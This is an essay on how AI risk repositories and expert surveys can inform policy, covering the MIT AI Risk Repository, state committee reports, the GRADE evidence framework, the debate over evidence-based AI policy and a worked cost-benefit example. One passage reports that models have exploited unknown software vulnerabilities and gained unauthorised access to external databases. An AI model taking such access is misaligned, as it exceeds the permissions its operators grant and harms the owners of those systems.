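The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the International AI Safety Report among the assessments that cite its resources. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has more than 100 expert authors and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A citation in the report brings the initiative's repository to the attention of many governments but gives them no guidance on how to respond to any risk. Stephen Casper is an author of both the report and the repository, so a government that finds the same risk in each should be careful about counting it as two independent opinions.

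The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) lists the repository as a 2025 AI Action Summit project intended to help decision-makers understand and prioritise risks.

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown have used the repository's categories to describe existing policy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* includes more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents from the AGORA archive as it stood on 23 March 2026. A language model classified each document by the risks it addresses. Georgetown's CSET reports that in a pilot on more than 950 of the documents, the most covered subdomains were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort.

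For now, legislators can use the map to find documents worth reading, and should read them before concluding that a risk at the bottom of that list has no law. Governance failure probably comes near the top because almost any law that creates a regulator or a reporting duty deals with weak oversight. The researchers chose their model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. If none of those documents mentioned multi-agent risks, the test couldn't show whether the model would recognise them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the patterns "indicative" and says a systematic validation study is under way.

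Migineishvili and colleagues compared the reports of 18 US state AI committees with the repository, counting every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly. Half the state reports mentioned unequal performance across groups, compared with 17% of the repository's documents. The figures for cyberattacks and weapons were 16% and 57%.

The result on unequal performance may come partly from the method. The researchers could assign one risk to several subdomains. In their example, biased training data that leads to unequal outcomes counted as both unfair discrimination and unequal performance. The MIT team gives each entry a single subdomain, which lowers its figure for unequal performance. The cut-off for marking a difference as notable was also loose. With 24 subdomains, four or five differences could pass it by chance, and the researchers marked five. The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks,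 while its table gives 16%. The 13% can't be right, because two reports out of 18 are 11% and three are 17%.

All 18 state reports omit misalignment, and the difference from the documents they were compared with is too large to put down to chance, but this doesn't show that the states were wrong. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that they compared general reports with documents chosen because they classify risks, which naturally mention more risks. A state committee may also have left misalignment to the federal government. A legislator who sees the comparison has good reason to ask the committee why it left the subject out.

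### Why a share of entries is not a share of harm

In their paper on the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues suggest training requirements for risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI systems. A regulator might use the percentage of risks in each group to help divide a budget, but it would also need several facts that the percentages don't contain.

The first missing fact is how much harm an average entry represents. If *n* is the number of entries attributed to a cause and *h* is the average harm per entry, then

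human share of harm = (n₁ × h₁) ÷ (n₁ × h₁ + n₂ × h₂ + n₃ × h₃)

where 1 stands for humans, 2 for AI systems and 3 for other causes. The three shares of entries are 38%, 42% and 20%. These are also the shares of harm only if the average harm is the same for each cause. If the average AI entry did three times as much harm as the others, humans would account for 21% of harm and AI systems for 68%. If the average human entry did three times as much, the figures would be 65% and 24%. The repository records nothing that would help a regulator choose between these cases.

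Harm per entry probably varies a lot. Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to release AI systems and neglect safety, accounts for about 1% of entries but tied for the highest average severity in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues. Toxic content accounts for 8% of entries and didn't reach the top five. The survey records opinions, but the experts were answering a question about harm, which entry counts don't measure.

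The paper's suggestion also assumes that the cause of a risk determines the remedy. Training helps people who make mistakes, but most of the human entries describe intentional acts, including fraud and weapons development, and required training won't stop people who intend to commit fraud. In the paper's breakdown by cause, intent and timing, intentional acts add up to about 23 of the 38 percentage points for human entries, and clearly unintentional ones to only about nine. Training requirements would therefore suit perhaps a quarter of the human entries.

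Technical measures can also reduce harm that people cause. For example, a developer can block some requests for help with a scam, whoever makes them. Saeri and colleagues found that experts assigned developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, including those that begin with a malicious user. Slattery and colleagues themselves observe that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance, which weakens the case for using the split between human-caused and AI-caused risks to guide regulators.

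A regulator choosing between measures needs to compare what each would prevent. Suppose 90% of a department's privacy leaks begin with a mistake by staff. A training course would prevent five leaks a year, and an output filter that costs the same would prevent 50. The department should buy the filter first, even though staff cause nearly all the leaks.

### Separating certainty from the strength of a recommendation

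Deciding whether to require a filter takes more than a good estimate of what it prevents. Under GRADE, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence, and a panel then makes a strong or conditional recommendation. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for nearly everyone it covers, so a government could usually adopt it as policy. A conditional one means the right choice depends on circumstances or on what people value, so a government should expect debate.

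In risk management, Ziosi and colleagues distinguish risk analysis, which estimates consequences and likelihood, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable. The criteria for acceptability come from an earlier planning stage, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework lists what a panel should consider. The table applies the main factors to a hypothetical rule that requires every public agency to have outside testers attack its chatbot before launch.

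| Factor | Question for the panel |
|---|---|
| Priority of the problem | How serious are leaks from public chatbots? |
| Benefits and harms | How many leaks would the rule prevent, and how long would it delay useful services? |
| Certainty of evidence | How far can the panel trust those estimates? |
| Values | How do the people affected weigh privacy against quicker help? |
| Costs and cost-effectiveness | Would the same money prevent more leaks elsewhere? |
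| Equity | Would small agencies have to give up their chatbots, and who would lose out? |
| Acceptability | Would suppliers allow outsiders to test their systems? |
| Feasibility | Are there enough qualified testers? |

A well-kept repository could help with the first three rows and perhaps with costs. The panel would have to learn the rest from agencies, suppliers and the public. Better data won't resolve every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues describe disputes about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely factual and disputes about who is responsible for them as largely moral. For example, whether a cloud company should be held responsible for what its customers' AI agents do depends on one's moral view of distant causes of harm.

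Because a recommendation depends on all these factors, a panel may make a conditional recommendation even when the certainty of evidence is high. If labels reliably reduced belief in both false and true posts, a panel could be sure of both effects and still disagree about whether to require labels.

GRADE generally discourages strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, but its guidance describes five situations in which a panel can reasonably make one. The AI examples in the table are suggestions.

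| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Life is at risk, and an action may help | Reverse a blood thinner in a patient who is bleeding into the brain | Disconnect an AI system suspected of disrupting a hospital |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or cost is not | Don't scan healthy people from head to toe for cancer | Don't have staff read every private conversation in the hope of catching misuse |
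| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Try antibiotics before surgery for a type of early stomach lymphoma | Choose the cheaper of two filters that appear equally good |
| Two options work equally well, but one may be more dangerous | Avoid certain blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy | Choose a chatbot without access to case files if it answers as well as one with access |
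| An option may cause catastrophic harm | Don't give testosterone to men with or at risk of prostate cancer | Don't release a model that may help people make biological weapons |

Possible catastrophe is the situation that matters most for AI, and also the easiest to abuse, because anyone can describe a disaster. In the medical example, testosterone has a moderate expected benefit, and how it could feed a cancer is well understood. A panel that cites possible catastrophe in a decision about an AI system should likewise explain how the system could cause it and what people would lose if the system were unavailable. Withholding a model that does little more than an existing one is much easier to justify than withholding one that would speed up medical research.

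### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn against holding AI regulation to too high a standard of evidence. They accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that easily measured or familiar harms meet a high standard sooner than diffuse or unprecedented ones. Companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems and can choose what to disclose. The paper compares this with earlier disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which calls for better evidence helped industries delay regulation.

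Suppose a regulator will act only if published tests show that a chatbot leaks personal data in more than one conversation in 10,000. A company that suspects its chatbot leaks data at twice that rate has an incentive not to run the test, or to keep the result private. In a graded repository, its chatbot would then be marked "no studies found", the same as a chatbot that nobody had reason to suspect.

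Tobacco and fossil fuels are persuasive examples partly because the warnings about them turned out to be right. A fairer test of the argument would include warnings that turned out to be wrong and rules that stayed in force after the fear had passed. Low evidence thresholds can also benefit established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that new competitors can't.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends rules that produce evidence, and uses California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as its model. Under that law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have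 powers to check their claims.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell similarly argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks. They list 15 goals, including incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides therefore largely agree on gathering evidence. Their harder disagreement is over rules that restrict what companies may do before that evidence is available.

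Policymakers can reasonably adopt a rule that generates evidence on weaker evidence than they would need for a ban. If a company has to report privacy leaks and few occur, the regulator has still learned something useful while imposing only a modest burden. Banning a useful service over leaks that turn out to be rare would deprive people of the service for little gain.

Such rules are still different from calls for more study. Migineishvili and colleagues found that many state committees mainly recommended further deliberation, more data collection or another committee. An advisory committee can't find out how often a chatbot leaks information if nobody has to show the committee the test results.

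Disclosure rules don't fully answer the objection about control either, because SB 53 still relies on companies to produce most of the evidence. Much therefore depends on how well public bodies check it. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some of its contributors also have ties to the industry. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

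Events since SB 53 passed in 2025 support the case for acting early, at least on cybersecurity. *Trust but Verify* reports that models have since exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A panel that dismissed these risks as hypothetical in 2025 would have had to reverse its judgement about a year later.

### A worked decision

Waiting for evidence has a cost that a panel can estimate. Suppose a harm would cost 1,000 units and has a probability of between 1% and 10%. A mitigation costs 5 units and would cut that probability by between 20% and 50%. Its expected benefit is

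probability × reduction × cost of the harm

At the low end, this is 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 2 units, less than the mitigation's cost of 5 units. At the high end, it is 0.10 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 50 units, ten times the cost.

| Probability of harm | Cut by 20% | Cut by 35% | Cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 10 | 17.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 20 | 35 | 50 |

Whether to adopt the mitigation therefore depends on the uncertain inputs. Panel members who do the arithmetic correctly should vote against it if they believe the lowest figures and for it if they believe the highest.

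The table also shows that measuring the mitigation's effect might settle the decision, even if the probability of disaster stays as uncertain as before. If the mitigation cuts the probability by 50%, it at least breaks even throughout the range. With a cut of only 20%, the probability must be at least 2.5% for the mitigation to break even. Researchers can often measure a filter's effect in an experiment, but nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

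If the panel can't wait for the experiment, it has to weigh the possibilities. If it treats every combination within the two ranges as equally plausible, the average benefit is about 19 units, and the mitigation costs more than it saves in about 6% of cases. Someone who thinks low probabilities are more likely might give equal weight to each doubling of the probability, so that 1% to 2% is as plausible as 5% to 10%. The average benefit then falls to about 14 units, and the chance of a loss rises to about 17%. The mitigation is worth buying under both assumptions, though the certainty of the evidence is very low.

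More research before acting would add little here. Under the first assumption, even a perfect study would save only about 0.06 units on average, because the mitigation rarely loses money and never loses more than 3 units. If waiting for the study reduced the expected net gain of 14 units by a tenth, that loss of 1.4 units would be more than 20 times what the study could save.

The answer depends on the mitigation's cost. If it cost 20 units, the average benefit under the first assumption would roughly equal the cost, and a good study could easily change the decision. An evidence threshold that ignores cost will be too strict for cheap measures and too lax for expensive ones. The calculation also has to count side effects, such as legitimate questions that a filter blocks, or it will favour action too often.

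### A proposal for three kinds of use

The standard a repository has to meet should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom. Someone who considers a risk that turns out not to matter loses a few minutes. A government that sets the wrong priorities neglects something more important, and one that adopts a bad rule burdens people who had no choice. The requirements in this table are a proposal, and no standards body has adopted them.

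| Use | What the repository should show |
|---|---|
| Listing risks to consider | The source and exact wording of each entry; the date of the last search; what the inclusion criteria leave out |
| Setting priorities | All of the above, plus linked duplicates; estimates of likelihood and severity with a deadline, a scenario and a range; the certainty of each estimate; whether anything could reduce the risk |
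| Justifying a binding rule | All of the above, plus the measured effect of the proposed mitigation on a stated outcome; certainty ratings by two people, with reasons; costs and side effects; a check that the results hold for current AI systems; a fixed version that passes the audit checklist |

When policymakers use a repository as a list of risks to consider, entries don't need certainty ratings, and requiring them would exclude new risks before anyone had looked at them. The main danger is that readers will assume the list is complete. Maintainers should state what they left out, such as documents about a single sector, so that readers know to look elsewhere.

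Expert estimates are acceptable for setting priorities if users can see how uncertain they are. The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues supplies several items in the table, and its two scenarios give a rough idea of which risks experts think people can reduce. But Saeri and colleagues warn that large falls in the estimated chance of catastrophe may partly reflect high starting points, so a priority list shouldn't rank risks by the size of the fall. They also note that a moderate risk that is easy to fix and a catastrophic risk that nobody can effectively mitigate might call for different approaches, such as restricting deployment in the catastrophic case.

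The survey can't justify a particular rule. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and they call for measures such as regulation, liability or mandatory insurance. They did not ask the experts whether any of these would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have. A government could reasonably use the survey to put dangerous capabilities on its agenda, but it would need other evidence to choose between insurance and a licensing scheme.

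Applied strictly, the last row would block nearly every rule on unprecedented harms, which is what Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell fear. The proposal therefore needs an exception that lets a government act without a measured effect if the case fits one of GRADE's five situations, or if the rule is cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce the missing evidence. The government should say publicly that it is using the exception and set a date on which the rule expires unless renewed. For example, a duty to report privacy leaks might run for three years, and the regulator would have to publish the number of leaks before the legislature votes on renewal.
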